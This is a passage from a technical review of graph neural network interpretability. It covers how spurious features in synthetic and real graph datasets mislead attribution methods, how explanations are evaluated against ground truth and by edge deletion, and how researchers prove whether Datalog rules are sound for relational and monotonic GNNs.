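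Spurious-Motif is still hard for recent methods. In *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection*, Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026) give no new result for ordinary training, but the most accurate of their specially trained networks scored 69% at b = 0.5 and 59% at b = 0.9. They also list an Attribution AUC for GNNExplainer, computed on edges instead of nodes, which fell from 0.63 at b = 0.5 to 0.59 at b = 0.9. That drop is two to three times the reported variation between runs at those two values.

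### Node features or graph structure

The planted feature can also be in the nodes while the rule concerns the edges. Karn and Jensen (2025), in *The Impact of Data Characteristics on GNN Evaluation for Detecting Fake News*, generated graphs of two classes. In one, the nodes are densely connected, as in a clique. In the other, they form a star, with one hub connected to all the rest. They then varied the node features:

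| Setting | Node features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | drawn from a different distribution for each class | all networks nearly perfect |
| Noisy | as above, but with 20% corrupted | GNNs better than the network without edges |
| Structure only | random noise | GNNs far better; the network without edges at chance |
| Clean, then shuffled | moved at random between nodes of the whole dataset | GNNs fairly stable; the network without edges at chance |

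The network without edges is a multilayer perceptron (MLP) that averages the features of all nodes and classifies the average. It was nearly perfect in the clean setting, so a GNN's high score there is no evidence that the GNN uses edges. The shuffled setting shows that GNNs can learn to classify the graphs by structure when the features are useless.

Karn and Jensen applied the same approach to GossipCop and PolitiFact, two real collections that many researchers use to test fake-news detectors. Each graph shows how one news article spread on Twitter, with the article as the root and the users who retweeted or replied as the other nodes. On GossipCop, the five GNNs scored between 91.2% and 96.1%. The MLP scored 90.8% according to the paper's results table, but 93.9% according to its text. Rewiring the edges at random left accuracy above 90%. More than 75% of the nodes are one step from the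 root, so the original edges carry little information beyond a star shape.

Shuffling the features had a less uniform effect. On GossipCop, two of the GNNs fell to chance, but two others, a GCN and GNNCL, still scored around 80%. After a random shuffle, a graph's features carry no information about its label, so this accuracy should come from the graph's size or edges. Karn and Jensen suggest that the two networks used size or density, which correlate with the label in these data. GossipCop has 314,262 nodes, 308,798 edges and 5,464 graphs. The number of edges equals the number of nodes minus the number of graphs, as it would if every graph were a tree. A tree's size determines its number of edges, so size and density would give the networks the same information here.

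Karn and Jensen plot accuracy during training for each setting, which indicates that they trained the networks on the shuffled or rewired graphs. Their results therefore show which information is enough to learn the task, but not which information a network uses when it has both kinds. A GCN that can reach 80% accuracy from size alone might not use size when it also has informative text features. One could test this by training the network on the original graphs and shuffling only the test graphs, as Shah and colleagues did with their artificial features.

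### How natural correlations differ

Planted features are usually few, strong and known in advance. Natural data may contain many weak correlations that add up. Suppose 25 independent features each match the label in 60% of graphs. A network that takes a majority vote among them is right about 85% of the time. Changing one feature would flip its prediction in only about 10% of graphs, so an experimenter who tested the features one by one could easily miss the problem. An experiment with one strong planted feature would not show whether a method can detect reliance on many weak ones.

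Knowing the feature also makes the evaluation easier. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues could count Q's atoms as ground truth because they had planted Q. With natural data, a high score on an atom outside the rule might reflect a spurious feature or an error in the attribution method, and there is no list of planted fragments to check it against.

A planted correlation can also draw attention away from others in the same data. Waterbirds is a collection of bird pictures in which the background correlates with the type of bird. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* finds that the larger number of land birds in the collection acted as a second shortcut. Early in training, the network predicted the same class for every picture.

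A spurious feature can also predict the label better than the causal feature does, though not when a rule generates the labels without noise. *Learning Invariant Graph Representations Through Redundant Information* (Halder, Dissanayake and Dutta, 2025) describes a case where the label is the causal feature plus some noise, and the spurious feature is the label plus a smaller amount of noise. Even a network with unlimited data and no simplicity bias would then have reason to use the spurious feature.

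Most planted features are also separate parts of the graph, such as a fragment, a base or a coloured node. Wu and colleagues give an exception in which each graph contains several copies of one motif, the type of motif determines the label, and the copies tend to form a line for one type and a ring for another. The spurious feature is the arrangement of the motifs. It may be impossible to remove without damaging the motifs. An attribution method that highlights the motifs' nodes would not show whether the network responded to the motifs or to how they were connected.

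## When attribution misses the rule, is the network at fault or the attribution method?

A low Attribution AUC has two possible causes. The network may rely on nodes outside the rule, or it may follow the rule while the attribution method misrepresents it. For the triangle rule and the red node, there are four combinations:

| The network | Attribution highlights the triangle | Attribution highlights the red node |
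|---|---|---|
| follows the rule | The attribution is right. Recolouring the red node changes nothing. | The attribution is wrong. Recolouring the red node changes nothing. |
| relies on the red node | The attribution hides the problem. Recolouring the red node changes the prediction. | The attribution reveals the problem. Recolouring the red node changes the prediction. |

The Attribution AUC depends only on the column, so it cannot distinguish a network that relies on the red node from one that follows the rule but has a faulty attribution. The test score may not help either, because it can be near-perfect in all four situations. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for GNN explanations, makes the same point about plausibility, the agreement between an explanation and human reasons. Low plausibility can come from the network or the explanation method, and the measure cannot separate the two. Sanchez-Lengeling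 and colleagues noticed that attribution accuracy fell late in training, which could also have either cause.

### When the ground truth is the wrong standard

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, criticise the usual practice of judging attribution methods by the ground truth. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) identifies common problems in how researchers generate synthetic data and how they evaluate and present explanations. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, summarises the objections of Faber and colleagues as four pitfalls.

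One pitfall is the bias term, a constant that a network adds regardless of the input. A network that has to distinguish motif A from motif B can output "A" by default and detect only B. Nothing in a graph with motif A then supports that prediction, so a faithful attribution method need not highlight the motif.

In *DT+GNN*, Müller, Martinkus and colleagues (2022) designed a type of GNN to be readable. After training, they replace its small neural networks with decision trees so that a person can follow every step. They trained it on BA-2Motifs, where each graph contains either a house or a five-node cycle. The network reached 100% accuracy by classifying a graph as "house" if it found at least five house nodes and as "cycle" otherwise. In a graph with a house, every node of the house had a high importance score, but in a graph with a cycle, only one node of the cycle did.

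Another pitfall is redundant evidence, where part of a motif is enough to determine the label. In the Tree-Cycle dataset, six-node cycles are attached to a binary tree, and the task is to predict whether each node belongs to a cycle or the tree. Apart from the root of the tree, only cycle nodes have exactly two neighbours. Müller and colleagues found that their network classified a node as part of a cycle if it was next to nodes with two neighbours. This check takes two rounds of message passing, during which a node receives information from at most five of the six cycle nodes. An attribution method that highlighted the whole cycle would therefore be wrong about this network.

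In a comparison of attribution methods, this is a flaw in the benchmark. But it also means the network does not follow the rule "the node belongs to a cycle". If someone attached a long chain of nodes to the tree, the nodes in the middle of the chain would have neighbours with exactly two neighbours each, and the network would classify them as belonging to a cycle. The dataset has no such chains, so test accuracy is still 100%.

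The house motif could cause a similar problem if its square or its triangle alone were enough to predict the label. Suppose a network uses only the triangle, and a faithful method gives the triangle's three nodes equal positive scores and all other nodes 0. The other two house nodes tie with the nodes outside the house, so the Attribution AUC is (3 × 1 + 2 × ½)/5 = 0.8. Taking the maximum over several sets of ground-truth nodes, as McCloskey and colleagues do, would raise this to 1.0, but only if the experimenter had listed the triangle as one of the sets.

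A trivial method can also match the ground truth without any information about the network. If the task is to classify a node in a house, a method that always highlights the node's nearest neighbours will often highlight the house. So will personalised PageRank, which scores nodes by how often a random walk from the node being classified visits them. Chaszczewicz reports that such baselines almost always beat more sophisticated methods on the early synthetic datasets.

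The last pitfall is that an attribution method's low score can be the network's fault. A network that performs poorly may not have learned to use the ground-truth nodes, and a network's architecture may force it to process other nodes as well.

On real data, the supposed ground truth may be wrong. Several papers treat NO2 groups as the correct explanation for MUTAG, a dataset of 188 molecules classified by whether they cause mutations. Müller and colleagues point out that every molecule in MUTAG has an NO2 group, so its presence cannot distinguish the classes. They give a solution, based on counting neighbours, that is 89% accurate.

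### Infection and Negative Evidence

Faber and colleagues created three benchmarks that aim to avoid these pitfalls. One, Infection, is a random directed graph in which some nodes are infected. The task is to predict how many steps each node is from the nearest infected node, following the direction of the edges. If the shortest route from an infected node to node v is i → a → b → v, the label of v is 3 and the ground truth is this path. If the route is unique, removing any of its edges changes the label, so none of them is redundant. Highlighting all of v's neighbours would not be enough, because most of them may be off the path.

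Some ambiguity remains because the label 3 also depends on the absence of a shorter route, which no set of edges in the graph can represent. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* reuses the benchmark but includes only nodes with a single shortest path and leaves out the class "5+", which has no ground-truth explanation.

The Negative Evidence benchmark has ten red nodes, ten blue nodes and 1,980 white nodes. The task is to predict whether a white node has more red or more blue neighbours. If it has three red neighbours and one blue one, the blue neighbour is evidence against the correct answer, so a good attribution method should distinguish it from the irrelevant white neighbours. GNNExplainer gives both the blue and white neighbours a score of zero, because its mask can only weaken edges, and weakening the blue edge increases the network's confidence in the correct answer. For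 tasks with two classes, *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* suggests using GNNExplainer to explain the opposite answer. It then keeps the blue edge and drops the red ones.

According to Chaszczewicz, no method did well on all three benchmarks. Gradient-based methods had mixed results, and the two methods designed for graphs, GNNExplainer and PGMExplainer, did worse.

### A correct prediction from the wrong edges

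In *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP with Differentiable Edge Masking*, Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020) tested attribution methods on a counting task. Each graph is a star with 6 to 12 outer nodes, each connected to the centre by a coloured edge. Given two colours, such as black and blue, the network has to decide whether there are more black edges than blue. A one-layer GNN classified every example correctly.

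The network has to count all the black edges and all the blue ones to make this comparison, so these edges are the ground truth. For each method, Schlichtkrull and colleagues measured how many of the edges it kept were relevant, and how many of the relevant edges it kept.

| Method | Kept edges that were relevant | Relevant edges that were kept |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure search | 100.0% | 16.7% |
| GNNExplainer | 100.0% | 16.8% |
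| GraphMask, fitted to each graph separately | 96.7% | 26.2% |
| Information bottleneck | 55.3% | 51.5% |
| Integrated Gradients | 88.3% | 93.5% |
| GraphMask, trained on many graphs | 98.8% | 100.0% |

Erasure search looks for the largest set of edges it can remove without changing the prediction. If a star has five black edges and three blue ones, it can remove everything except one black edge, because black edges still outnumber blue ones. If there are at least as many blue edges as black ones, it can remove every edge, because black edges still don't outnumber blue ones. GNNExplainer and the version of GraphMask fitted to each graph found the same kind of solution. The remaining edges produce the right prediction but misrepresent how the network reached it. Schlichtkrull and colleagues call this hindsight bias, because the method searches for a small subset after the prediction is known.

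To solve this, they trained one small network on many graphs to select which edges to keep. Its inputs are the states of the two nodes and the message between them, but not the final prediction. It therefore can't single out one particular black edge as sufficient, and it has to treat similar edges alike. A learned constant replaces the message of each dropped edge, so the number of messages a node receives stays the same.

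Integrated Gradients did much better than GNNExplainer here, but not in a network that answers questions about text. Skipping that network's bottom message-passing layer lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points, while skipping the top layer lowered it by 7. But Integrated Gradients assigned only 11.3% of its total attribution to the bottom layer, and GNNExplainer only 4.3%.

### Deleting edges creates unfamiliar graphs

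When no ground truth is available, researchers often test an attribution by deleting parts of the graph. A common measure keeps only the highlighted subgraph and compares the network's outputs:

change = | p(highlighted subgraph) − p(whole graph) |

where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. The faithfulness score is 1 minus the average change, so it is high if the highlighted subgraphs produce nearly the same outputs as the whole graphs.

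Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) argue in *GInX-Eval* that the change in a network's output after edges are deleted is an unreliable measure of their importance, because the network never saw the resulting fragments in training. When they extracted valid toxic fragments from toxic MUTAG molecules, the network classified the fragments as non-toxic, and its internal representations of them were closer to those of non-toxic molecules. The output may therefore change only because the remaining graph is unfamiliar, not because the deleted edges were important.

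Amara and colleagues also scored three artificial explanations: the ground truth, its inverse and random edges. On BA-2Motifs, the random edges had the highest faithfulness. On a dataset of handwritten digits, the inverse of the ground truth scored highest by far. The ranking of methods also depended on whether the test removed edges completely or set their weights to zero.

GInX-Eval, their alternative, trains the network further on the reduced graphs so that they are no longer unfamiliar. It removes the highest-ranked 10% of edges from every training and test graph, continues the training, and measures the test accuracy. It then does the same with 20%, 30% and so on. The score after removing a share t of the edges is

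GInX(t) = 1 − test accuracy

A second score, EdgeRank, is higher if the accuracy falls early:

EdgeRank = Σ (1 − t) × (GInX(t + 0.1) − GInX(t)), summed over t = 0, 0.1, …, 0.8

If removing the first 10% of edges lowers accuracy from 100% to 50% and further removals have no effect, EdgeRank is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. If the same drop comes only at the last step, EdgeRank is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

On six datasets, most of the methods that Amara and colleagues tested usually did no better than picking edges at random. GNNExplainer and PGMExplainer did better than the gradient-based methods, the opposite of what Faber and colleagues found.

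The extra training solves one problem but also changes the network under study. Suppose that nearly every triangle in the data comes with a square, and the network relies on the square. A faithful method ranks the square's edges first, and GInX-Eval removes them from every graph. The network can then learn to use the triangle instead, so its accuracy stays high and the faithful method gets a poor score. Amara and colleagues acknowledge that when edges are correlated, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. GInX-Eval thus tests whether the removed edges contain information that the rest of the graph lacks, and edges that matter to the original network can fail that test.

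### When attribution hides a spurious feature

A high Attribution AUC can be misleading too. As before, let t be 1 if the graph contains a triangle and r be 1 if it contains a red node. Suppose a network computes

F = 2·t·r − r

and predicts a positive if F is above 0.5. The output is 1 if both features are present, 0 for a triangle alone, −1 for a red node alone and 0 for neither. The network therefore accepts only graphs with both. On the 1,000 graphs of the triangle example, it is wrong only on the five that have a triangle but no red node, so its accuracy is 99.5%.

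For a graph with both features (t = r = 1) and a baseline of t = r = 0, the derivative with respect to r is 2t − 1, so Integrated Gradients gives r a score of ∫₀¹ (2α − 1) dα = 0. The derivative with respect to t is 2r, so t gets ∫₀¹ 2α dα = 1. If the triangle's three nodes share this score equally, the Attribution AUC is 1.0. Yet recolouring the red node lowers the output from 1 to 0 and makes the prediction wrong. The score for r is 0 because increasing r lowers the output in the first half of the path and raises it in the second, and these effects cancel when averaged.

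Chaszczewicz describes a general theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues (2022). It covers attribution methods whose scores add up to the change in output and whose scores for a sum of two functions equal the sum of the scores for each function. Integrated Gradients has both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that users of such methods cannot, in general, identify spurious features better than by random guessing. The theorem rules out a guarantee for all networks, but it does not show how often attributions mislead people about trained networks.

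Attributions can also look right because they barely depend on the network. Chaszczewicz recounts an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues (2018), who applied attribution methods to image networks that had random weights or had been trained on random labels. Only two methods fully passed the test. The others produced similar maps whether or not the network had learned anything. Several still highlighted the digit in an image of a handwritten zero, for example. But Chaszczewicz notes that failing this test with one network and task does not show that a method ignores the weights in general.

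Zhao et al. (2023), in *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment*, tested whether explanations reveal a deliberately planted bias. Their MixMotif dataset has 3,000 graphs, each with a motif attached to a base, and a setting that controls how strongly motif and base correlate. If a network is trained on biased data, a good explanation should reveal the network's dependence on the base. They report that PGExplainer, which trains one model to select important edges in many graphs, gave misleading explanations, especially when there was a bias, and that their own method did better.

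Self-explaining GNNs are meant to avoid such errors by making the explanation part of the prediction. An extractor selects a subgraph, and a classifier makes the prediction from that subgraph. But the extractor has access to the whole graph. Suppose it selects the triangle only if there is also a red node somewhere, and the classifier predicts positive whenever it receives a triangle. For every graph that the network classifies as positive, the explanation is exactly the triangle, although the prediction also depends on the red node.

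The selected subgraph can even be meaningless. The extractor could compute the label itself, then select one arbitrary edge for a positive label and two for a negative one, so that the classifier only has to count edges. Training that rewards accurate predictions and small subgraphs would not penalise this. To detect either problem, the experimenter has to change something outside the selected subgraph and rerun the whole network, including the extractor.

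### Four methods compared in 2026

*Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues, 2026) compared four attribution methods on artificial graphs with planted signals that imitate gene activity. The methods were saliency (the gradient alone), Integrated Gradients, GNNExplainer and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the layers and divides it among the inputs.

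In the simplest test, one gene determined the label. Saliency always ranked this gene first, GNNExplainer did so in 90% of cases, and Integrated Gradients and LRP did so in 70%. In the other tests, the signal involved a hub (a central gene and its neighbours), a pathway (a group of genes that become more active together), or a cascade (a branching sequence with increasing activity). The table shows the average share of the total attribution, ignoring signs, that fell on the nodes with the planted signal.

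| Signal | Saliency | Integrated Gradients | GNNExplainer | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Pathway | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Cascade | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.77 |

The networks had perfect test accuracy, and Higgins and colleagues conclude that the differences come from the attribution methods. That conclusion is sound for comparisons between methods, since all four explained the same network. But it does not explain why even the two best methods put 28% of the attribution for pathways on other nodes. The network may depend slightly on those nodes without making errors on the test set, or both methods may have similar inaccuracies.

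Higgins and colleagues then applied the methods to a network that classified breast cancer data with a balanced accuracy of 89.7%. Its nodes were genes, and its edges were known associations between their proteins. Integrated Gradients concentrated attribution in the neighbourhoods of four well-known cancer genes by a factor of 4.4 to 11.2, the most of any method, but its AUC for ranking the genes in these neighbourhoods above others was only about 0.3. Saliency had a factor of about 2 and an AUC of about 0.6, so which method looks better depends on the measure.

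Integrated Gradients also gave the four cancer genes a score of 0 and their direct neighbours the highest scores. This task has no known rule, so these scores don't show whether the network ignores the four genes or the method fails to detect their influence.

### What a counterexample settles

On a rule-generated task, the experimenter can check whether the network is at fault without trusting the attribution method. McCloskey and colleagues did this when they edited highlighted atoms and found molecules that their networks misclassified. The rule gives the correct label for every edited graph, so a wrong prediction proves that the network does not follow the rule on all inputs. The attribution only helps the experimenter choose which atoms to edit, so the proof would hold even if they had found the same graph by chance.

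It is harder to show that the network failed because of the highlighted feature. The edited graph may be unlike the graphs the network was trained on, as with the fragments that Amara and colleagues studied. One control is to make edits of the same size to similar nodes with low attribution scores. If editing the highlighted nodes changes 60 of 100 predictions and the control edits change only two, the difference from the training graphs is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

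The same approach can show that an attribution is wrong. In the star graph, an explanation consisting of one black edge suggests that one black edge is enough for a positive. A star with one black edge and three blue ones should then be positive, but a network that compares the number of black edges with the number of blue edges classifies it as negative.

If an edit has no effect, the attribution method is not necessarily at fault. The "either" network, for example, fails only when the experimenter adds a red node to a graph without a triangle, so the experimenter has to try adding the suspected feature as well as removing it.

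A counterexample also does not show how often the network fails. Even if only 1% of possible edits cause an error, someone who tries 100 independent edits has a 63% chance of finding at least one.

Even a complete record of the edits would not give the error rate on ordinary inputs. Of the 1,000 graphs in the triangle example, 495 have both a triangle and a red node. If a network requires both features, recolouring the red nodes produces an error in all 495, although the network is wrong on only 0.5% of the original collection. In a new collection where half the graphs with triangles have no red node, the same network would miss half the positives. To estimate the error rate in use, the experimenter needs a random sample of the graphs the network will be used on, with labels computed by the rule.

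## Can the rule a network follows be extracted and checked exactly?

For some networks, researchers can prove from the weights how the network treats every possible graph. Testing alone cannot prove that a network follows a rule, because there are infinitely many graphs to test, although one wrong prediction proves that it does not. Most of the work on such proofs concerns GNNs that predict missing facts in knowledge graphs.

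### Knowledge graphs, Datalog and soundness

A knowledge graph stores facts as labelled edges between entities. For example, the fact capital_of(Paris, France) is an edge labelled "capital_of" from Paris to France. Such graphs usually lack many true facts, and a GNN can learn to predict them.

Datalog is a logical language for deriving new facts from known ones. One small rule is

capital_of(x, y) → located_in(x, y)

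The premise comes before the arrow and the conclusion comes after it. If the data contain capital_of(Paris, France), the rule derives located_in(Paris, France). A premise can combine several facts with "and". These rules don't contain "not", so adding facts to the data can produce new conclusions but never remove old ones. Logicians call this property monotonicity.

Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, define a rule as sound for a network if the network predicts every fact that the rule derives, on any dataset. The rule is complete if it derives every fact that the network predicts. In symbols, with T_r(D) for the facts that rule r derives from dataset D and T_N(D) for the facts that network N predicts,

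r is sound if T_r(D) ⊆ T_N(D) for every D, and complete if T_N(D) ⊆ T_r(D) for every D.

A network follows a rule exactly only if the rule is both sound and complete for it. The triangle rule is sound but not complete for the "either" network, which accepts any graph with a triangle or a red node. Every rule is sound for a network that predicts every possible fact. A spurious rule can also be sound, as "a graph with a red node is positive" is for the red-node detector.

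### Proving that a rule is sound

Morris and colleagues studied R-GCN, a GNN with separate weights for each type of relation. One layer computes

new h(v) = σ( b + A h(v) + Σ B_c Σ h(u) )

The outer sum runs over the relation types c, and the inner sum runs over the neighbours u connected to v by relation c. A and B_c are weight matrices, b is a constant, and σ is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Each position in a node's state is called a channel. In the last layer, each channel stands for one kind of fact, which the network predicts if the channel's value reaches a threshold. To predict relations, the method adds nodes that represent pairs of entities, so that a relation between two entities becomes a label on one node. This works only for pairs that already occur together in some fact.

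A channel is safe if its value depends only on non-negative weights, through all the layers. Adding facts to the data can then never lower its value. To check a rule for a safe channel, one only needs to run the network on the smallest datasets that satisfy the premise. For the rule about capitals, there are two, because x and y can be different entities or the same one:

{capital_of(a, b)} and {capital_of(a, a)}

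If the network predicts located_in(a, b) from the first dataset and located_in(a, a) from the second, the rule is sound, because every dataset that satisfies the premise contains a copy of one of these two, and the extra facts cannot reverse the prediction. If the network does not make the expected prediction on one of them, that dataset is a counterexample.

Some channels with negative weights are also monotonic. If a value can only fall as facts are added, multiplying it by a negative weight gives a value that can only rise. Morris and colleagues track these effects from layer to layer and apply the same check to every channel whose value they can show never falls.

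### Proving that no rule is sound

Adding enough facts can push other channels below the threshold. Suppose a network's score for a fact is 3 if the rule's premise holds, minus 0.1 for each irrelevant neighbour, and the threshold is 1. With 20 irrelevant neighbours, the score is 1 and the network still predicts the fact, but with 21 the score is 0.9 and the prediction fails, although the premise holds. If no entity in the test set has more than 20 irrelevant neighbours, this error does not occur in testing.

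Morris and colleagues call a channel unbounded if adding nodes can lower its value without limit. In a two-layer network, they attach a new node b to a node v, then attach d more nodes to b. After the first layer, some numbers in b's state grow in proportion to d. If the second layer's weights turn this growth into a negative contribution to the channel at v, a large enough d brings the channel below the threshold for predicting its fact. The construction only adds facts, so any Datalog premise that held before still holds, and no Datalog rule that concludes that channel's fact can be sound.

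The search for unbounded channels covered 1,000 random combinations of labels for the added nodes and relation types for the added edges. One combination with a negative contribution proves that the channel is unbounded. If none is found, the channel could still be unbounded.

### Near-perfect accuracy without a sound rule

The experiments used LogInfer, a framework that adds the consequences of known rules to an existing knowledge graph. Morris and colleagues started from WN18RR, which contains relations between word meanings, and FB15K-237, which contains general facts. They added the consequences of two simple kinds of rule:

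- hierarchy: R(x, y) → S(x, y)
- symmetry: R(x, y) → R(y, x)

They also made "super-hierarchy" versions with many more consequences of hierarchy rules, to make the rules as easy to learn as possible. For each true fact in the test, they created a false one by changing the relation between the same two entities. They compared ordinary R-GCNs with networks whose negative weights they set to zero after each training step. The table gives averages over ten runs.

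| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary R-GCN | Accuracy, non-negative weights | Generating rules sound for R-GCN | Generating rules sound with non-negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN, hierarchy | 98.87% | 98.75% | 0% | 100% |
| WN, symmetry | 98.95% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| WN, super-hierarchy | 99.66% | 99.67% | 0% | 98% |
| FB, hierarchy | 92.21% | 97.47% | 0% | 54% |
| FB, symmetry | 94.03% | 98.11% | 0% | 91% |
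| FB, super-hierarchy | 98.87% | 99.67% | 0% | 52% |

Every output channel of every ordinary R-GCN was unbounded, so no Datalog rule was sound for these networks, including the rules that generated the data. On WN super-hierarchy, their accuracy was within 0.01 percentage points of that of the other kind of network, which had learned 98% of the generating rules soundly.

Networks with non-negative weights could also score well without following all the generating rules. They scored 99.67% on both super-hierarchy datasets, but only 52% of the generating rules were sound on the FB version. Each of the other 48% failed on one of the smallest datasets that satisfy the rule's premise. These counterexamples are much simpler than ones that add a huge number of nodes, but they may still be unrealistic, since the failing dataset could relate an entity to itself.

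### What unsoundness implies

The test is so strict that almost any network without restrictions on its weights would fail it, though Morris and colleagues describe the absence of sound rules as very surprising, given how simple the generating rules were. If a network's weights are random and as often negative as positive, each of the 1,000 combinations has about an even chance of exposing a given channel. To prevent this, training would have to remove nearly all negative influences, but ordinary training is unlikely to remove those too small to cause errors on the training data.

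Unsoundness means that the network fails on some possible input, which may be unlike any real one. The proof guarantees that adding enough nodes will reverse a prediction, but it could take 21 nodes or 21 million. If real entities have up to 50 neighbours, a threshold of 21 would cause many errors and one of 21 million would cause none. Unsoundness is therefore weaker evidence of a problem than reliance on a feature that varies in the data, such as the red node. A network that detects triangles almost perfectly, but whose score drops by a millionth of a point for each extra node, has no sound rules, while the red-node detector has a sound rule about colour.

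An experimenter could test how much the unsoundness matters by adding irrelevant nodes until the prediction changes, then comparing the number added with neighbourhood sizes in the data. If the two are close, the network may be relying on the number of neighbours as a spurious feature.

### The cost of sound rules

Morris and colleagues also tried to make only some channels monotonic. After each pass through the training data, they set the smallest weights to zero, using the lowest cut-off that made more than a chosen share of the output channels provably monotonic. They call this weight clamping. They tested it on WN data with two kinds of rules. Some predicates followed an ordinary hierarchy or "cup" rule, which has three facts in its premise. The others followed a rule with "not":

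R(x, y) and not S(y, z) → T(x, y)

Adding S(y, z) to the data cancels the conclusion, so a fully monotonic network cannot follow this rule. The table's shares of sound rules cover only the generating rules without "not".

| Minimum share of monotonic channels | Accuracy, hierarchy and "not" | Sound rules | Accuracy, cup and "not" | Sound rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no clamping | 89.0% | 0% | 83.3% | 0% |
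| above 0% | 79.5% | 0% | 77.2% | 0% |
| above 25% | 71.1% | 8% | 71.2% | 10% |
| above 50% | 69.6% | 30% | 66.8% | 34% |
| all weights non-negative | 66.9% | 52% | 62.7% | 50% |

Accuracy fell as the number of sound rules rose. Even the mildest clamping lowered accuracy by 6 to 10 percentage points, without making any generating rule sound. With all weights non-negative, the network for the cup data found 85% of the true facts, but only 59% of the facts it predicted were true. Morris and colleagues infer that the network had learned the second kind of rule without the "not".

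The trade-off depends on the data. On three standard benchmarks without added rules, non-negative weights raised test accuracy from 94.0% to 95.2% on WN18RRv1, from 68.4% to 75.0% on FB237v1, and from 60.4% to 91.9% on NELLv1. These gains may partly reflect the choice of threshold, since Morris and colleagues had few useful validation examples for setting it.

### Monotonic networks with scoring functions

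Many link-prediction systems use a scoring function instead of nodes that represent pairs. The GNN computes a state for each entity, and the scoring function turns two states and a relation into a number. In RESCAL, for example, the score for relation R between entities with states h and t is hᵀ M_R t, where M_R is a matrix of weights. A scoring function allows predictions about pairs of entities that do not occur together in any known fact.

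Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau (2025), in *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions*, made such systems monotonic by requiring the weights of both parts to be non-negative. This doesn't work for scoring functions based on the distance between h and t, because raising a number in one state can increase the distance. The table shows their results for networks that take the maximum over neighbours. Each cell gives, in percent, the accuracy of the standard network, the accuracy of the monotonic one, and the share of generating rules that were sound for the monotonic one.

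| Scoring function | WN, hierarchy | WN, symmetry | WN, cup and "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistMult | 89.9 / 85.1 / 52 | 96.6 / 92.3 / 88 | 75.0 / 69.7 / 40 |
| RESCAL | 92.7 / 88.6 / 60 | 96.1 / 94.3 / 92 | 78.0 / 73.2 / 40 |
| TuckER | 93.0 / 87.5 / 56 | 96.2 / 91.3 / 80 | 77.5 / 71.5 / 40 |
| NAM | 92.1 / 67.9 / 48 | 95.7 / 72.2 / 40 | 76.7 / 59.7 / 45 |

Monotonic networks did 2 to 6 percentage points worse than standard ones with the first three functions and 17 to 24 points worse with NAM, which uses a neural network to compute the score. The soundness check works only for monotonic networks, so the results don't show whether they recovered more of the generating rules than standard ones did.

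A high count of sound rules can also be a bad sign. On NELLv1, an average of 970 of the 980 possible rules with a single fact in the premise were sound for the monotonic NAM networks. These networks found all the true facts in the test, but only 52% of their positive predictions were correct, so they accepted almost everything.

Some sound rules come from the scoring function rather than the data. DistMult gives the same score when two entities are swapped, so a network that uses it and predicts capital_of(Paris, France) must also predict capital_of(France, Paris).

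Even the right rule, if it is sound for a network, can force the network to make false predictions. In these experiments, all entities started with the same features. In a dataset with only two facts, capital_of(Paris, France) and capital_of(Tokyo, Japan), Paris and Tokyo therefore get identical states, and so do France and Japan. If the rule about capitals is sound, the network predicts located_in(Paris, France), but located_in(Paris, Japan) gets the same score, so the network predicts that too. If the network is monotonic, adding facts to the dataset cannot remove the false prediction. Training is unlikely to discourage it, because the negative examples came from changing the relation in a true fact, so they never included a pair of entities with no true fact between them.

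For monotonic networks that take the maximum over neighbours, Morris and colleagues proved that a finite set of Datalog rules reproduces every prediction on every dataset. In principle, one can compute this set by listing all candidate rules up to a certain size and keeping the sound ones. Each rule in the set has separate conditions for the two entities, which limits what such a network can learn. For example, the rule "if x is a parent of z and z is a parent of y, then x is a grandparent of y" can be sound only if a cruder rule is also sound, such as "if x has a child and y has a parent, then x is a grandparent of y".

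### Networks that average over neighbours

Non-negative weights do not make a network monotonic if it averages over neighbours. Suppose a network classifies a node as positive when at least half of its neighbours have some property. A node whose only neighbour has the property is positive. Adding two neighbours without the property lowers the share to one third, and the prediction becomes negative. The rule "a node with a neighbour that has the property is positive" is therefore unsound for this network. *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (Morris and Horrocks, 2025) uses this example to show that some networks of this type match no set of rules in first-order logic, which allows "not" and "for all" but cannot compare such counts.

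They also proved that, for a broad class of monotonic rules, every sound rule reduces to simpler sound rules that mention only the node's own labels and the types of its edges, so it can never depend on the properties of a neighbour. In link prediction, these simpler rules have the form "if certain relations hold from x to y, then another relation holds from x to y". A symmetry rule does not fit this form, because it reverses x and y.

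This explains how the averaging networks with non-negative weights could reach 100% test accuracy on the WN symmetry data with an average of only 0.4 sound monotonic rules each. The summing networks with non-negative weights also reached 100% there, and all the generating rules were sound for them.

Sound rules can also expose a network's mistakes. LUBM is a dataset about universities, and the task is to predict each entity's type. Networks that use mean aggregation and non-negative weights scored 91.5% on it, but one of their sound rules was that everything is a publication. Morris and Horrocks attribute this to publications in LUBM having no incoming edges. On FB237v1, the networks had an average of 29 sound rules with no premise.

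For individual predictions, Morris and Horrocks construct a sound rule from the part of the graph around the entity. The rule limits how many neighbours the entity may have, because extra neighbours could dilute the average taken over them. On LUBM, these rules averaged 25 conditions. Using simpler sound rules where possible reduced this to 11, and the simpler rules explained all but 22 of 1,990 correct positive predictions.

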